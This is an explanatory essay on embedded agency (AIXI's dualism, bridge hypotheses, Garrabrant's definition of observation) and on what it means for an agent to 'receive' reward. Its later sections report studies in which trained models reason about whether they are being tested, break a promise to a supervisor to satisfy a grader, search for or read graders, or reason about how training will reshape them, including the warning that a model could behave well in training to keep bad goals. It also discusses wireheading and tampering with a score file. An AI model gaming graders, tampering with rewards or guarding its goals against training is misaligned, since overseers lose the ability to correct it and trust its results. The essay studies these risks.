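A dualistic agent can't represent some ordinary events. Suppose an approximation to AIXI controls a robot, and a heavy shelf might fall on it. One of the programs AIXI uses to model its environment could produce a black camera image after the fall and ignore all later commands to the motors. A program could also stop producing percepts altogether, and AIXI can assign some probability to this. But no program can include the shelf crushing the computer that chooses the actions, or a technician replacing its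 software, because every program receives the actions from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI's policy is "not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment".

AIXI also can't consider a world that contains another AIXI. All its hypotheses are programs that a computer could run, and AIXI isn't one.

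### An observer outside the world

Alexei at his screen is only an illustration, though he closely resembles the little man in the head. In the formula, a percept is a string of symbols, used only to separate the programs that match it from those that don't. The definition of AIXI states exactly how percepts lead to actions, so it doesn't rely on an inner observer to explain perception.

The resemblance to the homunculus problem is in the last step of perception. One of AIXI's programs can describe a world in which light bounces off the shelf, enters the camera and changes a voltage, and it then outputs a percept to AIXI. The program can't describe how the voltage affects AIXI, because AIXI isn't in that world.

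Dualism and the homunculus fallacy are separate mistakes, though. Someone could believe in a little man inside the skull who is made of ordinary cells. He would be part of the world, but his eyesight would still need explaining. AIXI's definition contains no unexplained seeing, but it is dualist because it places the agent's computation outside the world. It therefore misdescribes any real robot, whose computer can be damaged just as its camera can.

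### Emmy's situation

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to affect. They call agents like her "embedded". An embedded agent has no well-defined input or output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

AIXI learns by starting with a complete description of every possible environment and ruling out those that conflict with its percepts. Emmy is too small to store a complete description of even one world that contains her, so she needs a different way to learn from what she observes.

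An agent's knowledge of itself can make choosing difficult. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and already knows it will take the $10. To work out what would probably happen if it took the $5, it has to divide by the probability of taking the $5, which is zero. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. With enough time, it takes the $5 because it proves that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing. This statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, since in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false.

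When the world contains copies of the agent, it can be unclear which input and output channels belong to it. If two robots run the same program and their cameras produce the same image, the program can't determine from the image which robot it is in. The same description of what "the agent" has observed applies to both robots, although each has its own camera, voltage and wheels. Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone in this position might reasonably think she controls both copies or only one, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself.

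### Agents that predict their own actions

The smallest change that might make AIXI embedded is to have it predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study this version, which they call joint AIXI. Joint AIXI treats the history of actions and percepts as one sequence and looks for programs that could have produced it.

Joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment, where each action is 0 or 1 and the next percept copies it. Ordinary AIXI would learn this, because one of its programs predicts every percept correctly by copying the action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match the action.

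Wyeth and Hutter also show that normalisation can repair this. Joint AIXI sets aside some probability for the sequence ending. For example, it might give 0.6 to the next symbol being 0, 0.2 to its being 1 and 0.2 to there being no next symbol. Normalisation divides the first two numbers by their total, 0.8, to get 0.75 and 0.25. The predictions then eventually become right in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with random events, but nobody has settled the question.

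The failure occurs only on sequences that no computer could generate, as if an opponent had picked the actions to cause confusion. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, which makes the failure less serious. Wyeth and Hutter regard an earlier design, reflective AIXI, as an excellent approach to embeddedness. Its programs can consult an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may consult the same device. This lets reflective AIXI consider worlds that contain agents like itself.

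Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine the two ideas. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which gives probabilities for the agent's next action as well as its next percept. As a result, the agent learns from its own actions. Suppose two robots of the same model meet in a corridor, and each can step to its left or its right. One of them gives a probability of 0.45 to both stepping left, 0.45 to both stepping right, and 0.05 to each of the two mixed cases. Before it acts, its probability that the other will step left is 0.5. Once it takes its own step left into account, that probability rises to 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. If it treated its action as an intervention from outside, its estimate would stay at 0.5.

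In this framework, an action changes the agent's beliefs by the same rule as a camera reading does. We could say that the agent observes its own action, although nothing has come in from outside. This can help similar agents to cooperate. However, Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent may also treat any departure from its usual behaviour as strong evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards, so it never departs from that behaviour and never finds out that this belief is wrong.

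*From AGI to ASI* (2026) credits this framework with solving two problems: AIXI cannot consider itself part of its environment, and it cannot consider other AIXI agents. The framework seems to solve the second problem, but it only partly solves the first. A universe can include the falling shelf, after which the robot's actions are all "stop". But when the ideal version of the agent plans, it replaces the predictions of its own actions with whichever policy would score best, so it plans as though it will still be in control after the shelf has fallen.

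The universes are also still described from the point of view of one agent, which Meulemans and colleagues call the "ego-agent". Each universe generates a strictly alternating series of actions and percepts for this agent. Its behaviour is now part of the world, but it still receives percepts as if from a screen and acts as if through a controller. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that other problems remain, including how an agent could safely change its own program.

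A model of the agent and environment together doesn't need a point of view. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* treats the joint process as a channel with no input, since nothing is outside it to provide one. Such a model can be much simpler than a model of the environment alone. In one example, a full model of a finite environment needs infinitely many states because it has to cover every sequence of actions any agent might try, while a model that covers only what can happen with one particular agent needs finitely many.

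### Agents made of the same stuff as the world

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made a more drastic change in a 2012 paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. According to Wyeth and Hutter, the paper proposes several degrees of embedding. In the most extreme, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the whole universe, and the machine can overwrite those bits as easily as any others. A falling shelf poses no special problem, because the agent and the shelf are both patterns on the tape.

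This model removes the screen, the controller and nearly everything else. Wyeth and Hutter complain that it makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. It doesn't specify which changes to the agent's bits count as observing, which as thinking and which as being destroyed.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) restores some of this structure. One of its example worlds is the Game of Life, an endless grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. People have built working computers out of patterns in this grid, so in principle it could contain an agent.

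Suppose we call a block of three by three cells in the grid the agent's internal state. Its next state depends only on those 9 cells and the 16 around them. Its state after two steps depends on the same 9 cells and the nearest 40 around them. We can therefore treat the surrounding cells as the agent's input. The rule that governs the whole grid uses their values to update the block, without any symbol passing from the environment into the agent.

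Lewandowski and colleagues describe an embedded agent by one function that gives its next internal state and another that gives its output, which are the rules u and p from the stimulus-process-response description. They prove that if the input includes everything around the internal state that can affect it, the agent is equivalent to an agent in the ordinary loop that can only partly observe its environment. So we can keep the standard description for an agent that is part of its world, as long as nothing outside the internal state affects it except through the input.

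That condition is hard to meet in practice. A robot's memory can change because its camera sends a signal, but also because a hammer hits it or a cosmic ray flips a bit. If we count only the camera signal as input, u is wrong whenever something else changes the memory. If we count every physical influence as input, u is always right, but being hit by a hammer becomes an observation. Engineers normally choose the narrower definition of input and shield the computer, so that the standard description is accurate nearly all the time.

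Embedding also limits what an agent can do. The nine-cell block has only 2⁹ = 512 possible states, and no finite agent can produce every sequence of behaviour. Lewandowski and colleagues use this limit to study agents that have to keep learning. In their experiments, an agent observed nothing but its own previous actions and had to produce behaviour that it could predict only by continuing to learn. Networks with purely linear layers continued to do this, but networks with a common kind of nonlinear unit did not. The agent's learning rule used these observations as it would have used observations from outside the agent.

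### Finding the observation in the physics

An embedded agent might model its world as physicists do, in terms of particles and forces. Such a model can predict where every electron in the agent's robot body will be, but it doesn't specify which physical events are the agent's camera readings. The agent needs to know this to compare the model with those readings. AIXI avoids this problem because the programs it uses as hypotheses output percepts directly.

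Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have argued that an agent therefore needs bridge hypotheses, which are rules linking its observations to physical events in its model. One such rule might be that the reading is 1 whenever the charge in a certain memory cell is above a certain level. An agent can test its bridge hypotheses the same way it tests its other hypotheses. Suppose a robot has two cameras and doesn't know which one supplies its readings. It could cover the left lens with its gripper. If the readings go dark, they come from the left camera.

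A bridge hypothesis singles out one place in the world, but I think it does so as the "You are here" arrow does on a shopping centre map, without bringing back a privileged observer. The arrow helps someone use the map, but it doesn't see the shops, and nothing special happens at the spot it marks. A thermostat's readings turn on the heater even though it has no bridge hypothesis. The inner observer would return only if we took the bridge to explain how physical events turn into experiences, because we would then have to say what has the experiences.

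In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) use a simple model of particles to examine what a physical observer can learn. They call the observer a "subject" and define it as a physical system with a "manifest variable", whose value counts as the subject's record. The subject learns about an object by interacting with it so that the record comes to depend on the object's state.

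For example, suppose positions and momenta can only be 0, 1 or 2, with 0 following 2 as on a clock. The subject is a pointer that starts at position 0 with an unknown momentum. The model allows an interaction that adds the object's position to the pointer's position and subtracts the pointer's momentum from the object's momentum. If the object is at position 2, the pointer moves to 2 and so records the object's position. But the object's momentum has changed by an unknown amount. Measuring the object's position has made its momentum harder to predict, even though everything in this world is deterministic. Alexei never has this problem, because looking at the screen doesn't disturb the game.

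Gonda and colleagues prove much more general limits. A subject that has only partial information about its starting state can learn at most half of an object's variables, even if its entire final state counts as its record. The limits are generally tighter for predicting an object's future than for working out its past.

What the subject learns depends on which variable we call manifest. In the example, the pointer's momentum doesn't change, so if the record were its momentum instead of its position, the subject would have learned nothing, even though the physical events would be exactly the same. The word "manifest" may also suggest that the variable is manifest to someone. For a robot, we can choose the variable without assuming an inner reader by asking which physical states affect what the robot does next. Gonda and colleagues can't use this test, because they deliberately leave the use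 of information out of their model.

They also accept that a record alone doesn't determine what the subject knows. Working out the object's position from the pointer requires knowing how the two interacted and where the pointer started. They treat this as background information that the subject has and that needn't be in the record. Brette's experimenter likewise had background knowledge that the animal lacked. In a complete account of a robot that draws such conclusions, this knowledge would also have to be somewhere in the robot.

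In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel try to describe an agent's observations without separately marking where the agent is in the world. Their agent's hypotheses cover both the physical state of the world and the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe is carrying out. Since the agent is a program, it can find itself among them. "I see a dark image" becomes something like "the universe is running my program on an input that includes a dark image". That could be true of two robots at once, without either one being the real observer.

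We can say that the universe runs a program only if we have reason to think its physical state depends on the program's result. This dependence is hard to express if the agent already knows the result. For example, the universe trivially counts as running 2 + 2, because no other result is possible. With ordinary probabilities, nearly every program would count as running all the time. Kosoy and Appel therefore use infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which can represent uncertainty that no single probability distribution can express.

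The theory removes the privileged place, but the agent still has to know which program it is. Under the theory's monotonicity principle, an agent also can't prefer that fewer computations take place. Most people would prefer that a computer not run a detailed simulation of someone being tortured, and it isn't clear how to fit this preference into the theory.

### Deciding whether to take an umbrella

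All these approaches still describe an observation as a value, a record or an input. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) defines observation without any of these. He calls that part of the paper speculative, but the definition is precise enough to work through.

Suppose Maria is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Three things can vary independently: the weather, what she does if it rains, and what she does if it is sunny. Garrabrant calls these factors. Each has two values, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. The "history" of a question is the smallest set of factors we need to answer it. The history of "Is it raining?" contains only the weather. Two questions are orthogonal, written ⊥, if their histories share no factors.

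Let A be the agent's choice, E a possible event, and W everything the agent cares about. Then A observes E, with respect to W, if both of these conditions hold:

1. A ⊥ whether E happens
2. A ⊥ W, given that E does not happen

If the agent's choice can't affect whether E happens, and makes no difference to anything the agent cares about when E doesn't happen, then the agent can safely choose as if E were true.

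Let A be what Maria does if it rains, and E be rain. Suppose she cares only about the weather and whether she is carrying an umbrella. Her choice and the weather are different factors, so the choice can't affect whether it rains. To check the other condition, we look at the four sunny worlds:

| Her choice if it rains | Her choice if it is sunny | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| take | take | sun, umbrella |
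| take | leave | sun, no umbrella |
| leave | take | sun, umbrella |
| leave | leave | sun, no umbrella |

Changing the first column never changes the last, so what Maria chooses for rain has no effect when it is sunny. Both conditions hold, so this choice counts as an observation of rain.

Maria's whole plan, which covers both kinds of weather, does not observe rain under this definition, because changing the plan can change whether she carries an umbrella in the sunny worlds. Under a further definition that Garrabrant gives for such cases, an agent observes which of several possibilities is true if its choice can't affect which one is true and we can divide the choice into parts, one for each possibility, so that each part matters only if its possibility is true. Maria's plan divides into a choice for rain and a choice for sun, so it observes the weather.

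Now suppose her curtains are closed and she has to make a single choice, to take the umbrella or leave it. Her choice still can't affect the weather, but it affects what happens both if it rains and if it doesn't. She no longer observes rain. We have represented the closed curtains by changing which choices affect which outcomes, without mentioning light or eyes.

This sense of "observe" is stricter than the everyday one when a person relies on a weather forecast that is sometimes wrong. What she chooses to do when the forecast is for rain also makes a difference on sunny days wrongly forecast as rainy. So she observes that the forecast is for rain, but doesn't observe rain. Likewise, a thermostat whose sensor is right nine times out of ten would observe the sensor's output and not the cold.

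These definitions treat observation as a pattern in what depends on what, so nothing has to travel from the weather to Maria, and she doesn't have to receive anything. They don't explain how a physical system comes to have that pattern. For Maria it takes eyes, a window and a brain, and for the thermostat a metal strip and a few wires.

The definition also excludes some things that people plainly see. Suppose someone who is very good at predicting choices puts a million dollars in a transparent box only if she predicts that you will turn down a smaller prize when you see the box full. You may be looking at the money, but you don't observe it in Garrabrant's sense, because your choice affects whether it is there.

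The other condition fails in a puzzle about a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid after tails. Suppose you see that the coin has landed tails. Your choice about whether to pay after tails also affects whether you get the $10,000 if it lands heads, so again you don't observe the result.

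These puzzles matter more for embedded agents than for Alexei. An embedded agent's plan is stored in the world, in a brain or a memory chip, where other people may be able to read it. Maria's plan for rain makes no difference on a sunny day, but it might if she had written it on a card and her sister had read it and borrowed the umbrella.

In both puzzles, light from the box or the coin reaches your eyes and changes your internal state, so you receive an observation in the sense given by u and p. Garrabrant's definition is instead about whether you can take what you have seen for granted when you decide what to do.

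## Reward as something an agent is said to receive

People who say an agent receives observations usually say it also receives rewards, the numbers a reinforcement learning algorithm uses to score behaviour. Abel and colleagues discuss the "reward hypothesis", which holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a "received scalar signal", a single number at each step. They also quote Sutton and Barto's remark that an agent is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives".

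In everyday English, a reward is something like a bonus or a treat, and whoever receives it normally enjoys it. Saying that an agent receives a reward can therefore suggest a homunculus with feelings as well as eyesight. If we explained a robot's learning by saying that something inside it likes high numbers, we would still have to explain the liking. This picture also leads people to expect that any agent trained with rewards will want more of them and, if clever enough, will cheat to get them. Some agents might, but to find out which, we have to look at where the reward number comes from and what it changes.

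### Where the number comes from

When a program learns to play a video game, a few lines of code usually calculate the reward from the change in the score. When a company trains a language model to write software, an automated grader may run tests on the finished code and output 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.

Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, describes the usual order of events. The model takes a series of actions, often over many separate attempts. After the model has finished acting, a reward function scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the high-scoring actions more likely.

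Animals are different, because they learn as they go and nobody outside them calculates a score. The standard diagram nevertheless puts the source of reward, called the critic, in the environment. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call this "seriously misleading" as a picture of animals. A dog's biscuit comes from outside, but the dog's own body generates the reward signal, for example in its dopamine system. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the learning system's environment into an external part, which contains the biscuit, and an internal part, which contains the critic and produces all of the animal's rewards.

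Their diagram now has a box labelled "agent" inside the organism, with sensations and rewards going into it, which looks very much like a homunculus. But in their experiments, the box contains only a standard learning algorithm called Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimates, Q, of how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. After taking action a in situation x and ending up in situation x′, it changes one entry:

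Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [r + γ max Q(x′, b)]

Here r is the reward, α sets how fast the estimates change, γ makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum is over the possible next actions, b. The reward is one term in a weighted average, which can be computed without anything inside the agent liking the reward.

Singh and colleagues also wanted to know which rewards an animal would evolve to have. They simulated an agent on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, standing in for reproductive success, went up by 1 for every time step it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a number for every combination of hunger and thirst, and let the agents learn for 75,000 steps.

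The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. It penalised thirst, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on fitness alone had a similar penalty. If avoiding thirst was too rewarding, though, the agent drank more and ate less. The successful agents' dislike of thirst, if we call it that, was a difference of 0.04 between two numbers, which the experimenters' search selected because agents with it ate more.

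*Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) also denies that the environment "gives" rewards. It says instead that some of the environment's states are more favourable to the agent's goals than others. This description works for an agent that already has goals, but an agent that learns from a grader may have none when the grader starts scoring it.

### One update, worked through

Suppose an agent can take action A or action B, and its policy has a single parameter, θ. The probability of choosing A is a logistic function of θ:

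P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The parameter starts at 0, so P(A) is 0.5. The agent happens to choose A, and a grader scores it 1. A simple policy-gradient method, which changes a policy directly to make high-scoring actions more likely, uses the rule

new θ = θ + step size × reward × slope

The slope is how fast the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises as θ increases. For action A, it equals 1 − P(A), which is 0.5 here. With a step size of 0.4,

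new θ = 0 + 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) ≈ 0.55

The agent is now slightly more likely to choose A. If the grader had given A a score of 0, θ would have stayed at 0. If the agent had chosen B and scored 1, the slope would have been −0.5, and P(A) would have fallen to about 0.45.

The reward changed the policy without being an input to it. P(A) depends only on θ, and the new policy contains no separate record of the reward. A reward of 2 with a step size of 0.2 would have produced the same policy.

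We could also count the learning rule as part of the agent. The reward is then an input, because it sets the next value of θ, and this larger agent receives it just as a thermostat receives a reading. So the whole learning system can receive a reward that the policy never receives. People who disagree about whether "the agent" gets reward sometimes mean different things by "the agent".

The sign of a reward is poor evidence of how anything feels, and an agent does not have to enjoy anything to learn from reward. Suppose one grader scores A 1 and B 0, while another scores A 0 and B −1. Starting from θ = 0, the first grader's scores raise θ by 0.2 when the agent chooses A and leave it unchanged when the agent chooses B. The second grader's scores leave θ unchanged after A and raise it by 0.2 after B. Each choice is equally likely, so the average change is 0.1 with either grader. If positive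 numbers were pleasant and negative ones painful, one agent would have only pleasures and the other only pains, although on average they learn the same thing.

### Breeding dogs and pressing buttons

Ringer concludes that we should think of reinforcement learning as selection rather than incentive. Ringer thinks telling 100 dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do is a better analogy than the common one of training a dog with biscuits. After many generations the dogs sit on command, although none has ever had a biscuit.

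This helps to explain an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent learned a video game with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went right, which is puzzling if it wanted the coin. During training, going to the coin and going right had earned the same scores, so training could have produced either behavior.

The comparison with breeding is imperfect because a policy-gradient method usually makes small changes to one model instead of choosing among many. A commenter on *Models Don't "Get Reward"* points out that the models training can reach depend on which ones are close to the current model. If θ were −10 in the example above, the agent would choose A about once in 22,000 attempts. Even if the grader assigned a huge reward to A, the policy would hardly change until the agent happened to try it.

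In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against the idea that trained agents will pursue reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the word's pleasant associations.

Suppose someone trains a robot to put away trash by pressing a button each time it does. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to put the trash in the bin. Later the robot becomes clever enough to work out what the button does. Turner asks why it would then press the button itself, since its training has strengthened computations about trash, not buttons. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would strengthen button-pressing, and the robot would put away less trash if it came to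 care about buttons.

Turner disputes the argument that, because training selects for high reward, it should produce agents that want high reward. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for passing on genes even though people mostly don't have that as their goal. Selection for reward also selects for whatever goes with it. If the goal is the only red object in every training room, training selects equally for seeking the goal and for seeking red things.

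Turner shows that pursuing reward doesn't follow automatically from being trained with it. Ringer's stronger claim, that a model will never learn the goal of getting more reward because it doesn't see the reward, doesn't follow. People have no sense organ for reproductive success, but someone who has read about evolution could decide to have as many descendants as possible. Similarly, a policy can have an internal state that represents what graders reward, even though it has never had a reward as an input.

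### Agents that do take reward as an input

Some agents receive rewards as directly as they receive observations. For example, a gambler's program might repeat its last action if it won and switch if it lost. Its internal state is the last action, its observation is the last reward, and its rules never change. The reward here is an input and not a training signal, the reverse of the worked example. A coding agent that reads its test results before trying again is similar. If a company also trains the agent on those results, they serve as both input and training signal. A comment on Ringer's essay makes the general point that designers can give a model its reward as an input, although common methods don't.

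AIXI also takes reward as an input and chooses actions to maximise the total. Turner accepts that AIXI would pursue reward but doesn't think real training will produce anything like it. He also limits his essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world.

Theorems guarantee that methods that estimate the value of every situation will find the best policy for the agent's reward. Turner objects that if these theorems applied to people, anyone's learning system could force them to cross the world for cocaine, because the high value of taking it would spread back through every step of the journey. The theorems assume that the agent tries everything often enough, which no sensible agent in the real world does. This is a good reply to the theorems, but it doesn't apply to a planner that can predict a large reward from an action it hasn't tried.

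Turner also admits that some people care about reward for its own sake. He thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were really hungry.

### Why training might produce a score-seeker

A policy could also learn to pursue its score even if the score is never an input. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might favour this because it may strengthen a single goal that applies in every situation more often than habits that help with only one kind of task. Turner had noticed this too. If an agent trains on both mazes and sonnets, thoughts about reward could help with both, but knowledge of mazes helps only with mazes.

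Language models also weaken one of Turner's arguments. He asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. A language model has read a great deal about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it can already have such thoughts, and training can strengthen them. Turner wrote in his essay that he had not yet analysed this case.

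We can't tell from these arguments how strong the effect is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, partly because arguments about this have been mostly qualitative. Meanwhile, researchers have looked for signs of score-seeking in models that companies have already trained.

### What trained models do

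Much of the evidence comes from o3, a language model released by OpenAI in 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model is in. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code.

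Metagaming became more common during training. OpenAI hadn't trained the model on alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend. Yet in these tests, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

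Later alignment training reduced metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of cases in a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, but only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent in a test with an impossible coding task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large fall means that the model stopped reasoning this way or just stopped writing that reasoning down. In ordinary use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of sampled conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agents and 0.03 percent of sampled turns by ChatGPT.

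Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test that doesn't rely on what a model writes about its reasons. They trained two copies of the same checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, the preferences were the other way round. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. They broke the promise at these rates:

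| Checkpoint of o3 | Grader said to reward completing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents contrasted the grader's taste with that of the company's leaders because a model that wanted to please its developers might otherwise have guessed that they shared the grader's taste. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, such as users or company leaders. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time. A model trained to cheat on coding tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

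This is the kind of evidence we needed to say that an agent uses information, because when the researchers changed an internal trace, the behaviour changed with it. The late checkpoint acted on a belief about what a grader rewards, which it got from documents rather than from being given a score, so a policy can pursue rewards that it never receives.

The result doesn't show that o3 was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Breaking the promise completed the task, so the task and the reward never conflicted. Højmark and colleagues leave open whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or for some further purpose. Training on so many documents may also have changed more than the intended belief.

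The activations of other models also provide evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, pushing the activations away from the model's representation of graders changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

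Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how training on its actions would affect future models. It did this without anyone trying to elicit it, in standard tests that didn't mention training. In some cases it reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later. They give examples but no rate, and their best guess is that the habit came from metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

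In these examples GLM-5.3 seems to be protecting goals that it thinks its developers want. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep those goals by behaving well during training. OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* (2026) lists similar cases, including some in which the model asked for a negative reward or for its outputs to be left out of training. This reasoning fits Turner's description of reward well, because it treats reward as something that will change the model, much as his robot might avoid the button to keep caring about trash. A request for a negative reward would make little sense if it came from someone inside the model who simply enjoyed high numbers.

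### The delusion box

An agent that takes control of its own reward signal, instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage, is said to be wireheading. The word recalls experiments from the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to send electric current into their own brains. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study the idea with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent can give the box a small program, d. If the rest of the environment outputs oᵉ, the agent gets

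o = d(oᵉ)

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which of four ideal planning agents, all based on AIXI, would reprogram it.

A reinforcement learning agent would, because its reward is part of its observation and it can set that part to 1, the maximum. Suppose it expects an average reward of 0.5 without using the box and thinks that the box exists with probability P. Trying to use the box earns at least P per step on average, even if it earns nothing when there is no box. Not using it earns at most 0.5P + (1 − P), which allows for a perfect reward of 1 when there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

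P > 1 − 0.5P

which means when P is above two-thirds. If r̄ is the average reward without the box, the general threshold is 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent whose goal is to get certain observations would program the box to produce them, and one that tries to predict its observations correctly would program it to produce something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would generally leave the box alone, since it would learn nothing about the outside world from output it had programmed itself.

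The agents that use the box do so because their formulas rank actions by numbers that depend only on their inputs, which the box lets them control, not because they enjoy it. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user, but add that, unlike a person, it keeps its ability to reason and to get information about the world. If the environment can also overwrite the agent's program, under some simplifying assumptions the best such agent acts exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, because the box guarantees it the maximum reward while its program is intact.

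### Wireheading without a recipient

There is no reason to expect every agent trained with rewards to wirehead unless we imagine someone inside it who enjoys them. We should still expect wireheading from planners that choose actions by how much reward they predict they will receive as an input. If such a planner finds an easy way to control that input, using it will have a higher expected reward than not using it.

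Policy-gradient training can also produce wireheading by accident. Suppose action A in the worked example is replacing the contents of the grader's score file with a 1. If the agent happens to do this during training, θ rises from 0 to 0.2 as before, and the agent becomes more likely to do it again, even if it doesn't know what the file is for. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can understand what pressing it would do, which guards against this kind of accident.

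We can't settle the question by looking at the training rule if the policy represents its grader. Such a policy might tamper with the grader, satisfy it honestly or look for weaknesses in its tests. Højmark and colleagues found that, in some tests, o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grader in up to a third of cases. A policy that looks for the answers this way is cheating, but it isn't setting its own score.

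A planner can also avoid the delusion box if its goal concerns the world instead of its inputs. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard recommends defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the environment. Such a cleaning robot would score each plan by how much trash its model predicts will be left on the floor. A plan to feed itself pictures of a clean floor would not score well, because the model would predict that the trash was still there. This works only if the model is accurate, but Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model has more urgent problems, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer could die trying to use it.

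## Illusions, self-reports and the observer that seems to remain

Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer usually stops seeing a hair dryer once a friend points out the trigger. Some illusions persist after correction. In the checker-shadow illusion, a cylinder casts a shadow across a board of light and dark squares. Square A, a dark square outside the shadow, and square B, a light square inside it, are exactly the same grey in the image. A looks darker than B even after the viewer confirms in a photo editor that the two match.

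People naturally describe this by saying "My brain shows me that A is darker, but I know it isn't." The sentence separates a brain that presents an image from a "me" who watches it. Abram Demski argued in 2021 that rejecting the homunculus fallacy is therefore not enough. *Homunculus*, an undated reply, quotes his complaint that talk of experience keeps falling into the pattern of "'experience' vs 'the experiencer'". Demski calls this the homunculus problem. A theory has the problem if it relies on an inner observer, but also if it removes the observer by leaving no place for the experience. He sets aside the question of why any physical process comes with experience at all, and looks for a way of talking about experience that works in many different cases.

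### Two patches of the same grey

The usual explanation of the illusion is that the brain corrects for the shadow, and what we see is the corrected picture. Suppose the board's dark squares reflect 30 percent of the light and its light squares 60 percent, and the shadow halves the light from 100 units to 50. The light coming from each square is then

A: 0.3 × 100 = 30

B: 0.6 × 50 = 30

If the visual system estimates the light falling on each square and divides by it, it recovers 0.3 and 0.6. These values are correct for the board but misleading about the image.

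The homunculus comes from the idea that the results of the division form a picture for someone to look at, not from the division itself. Demski also objects that this picture wouldn't match what people see. With the corrected values, every light square would be 0.6, so the picture would have no shadow, but people do see the shadow. A defender could answer that the correction is only partial, so the picture keeps a weaker shadow. Demski suspects, but isn't sure, that no single picture would fit everything people say about the squares.

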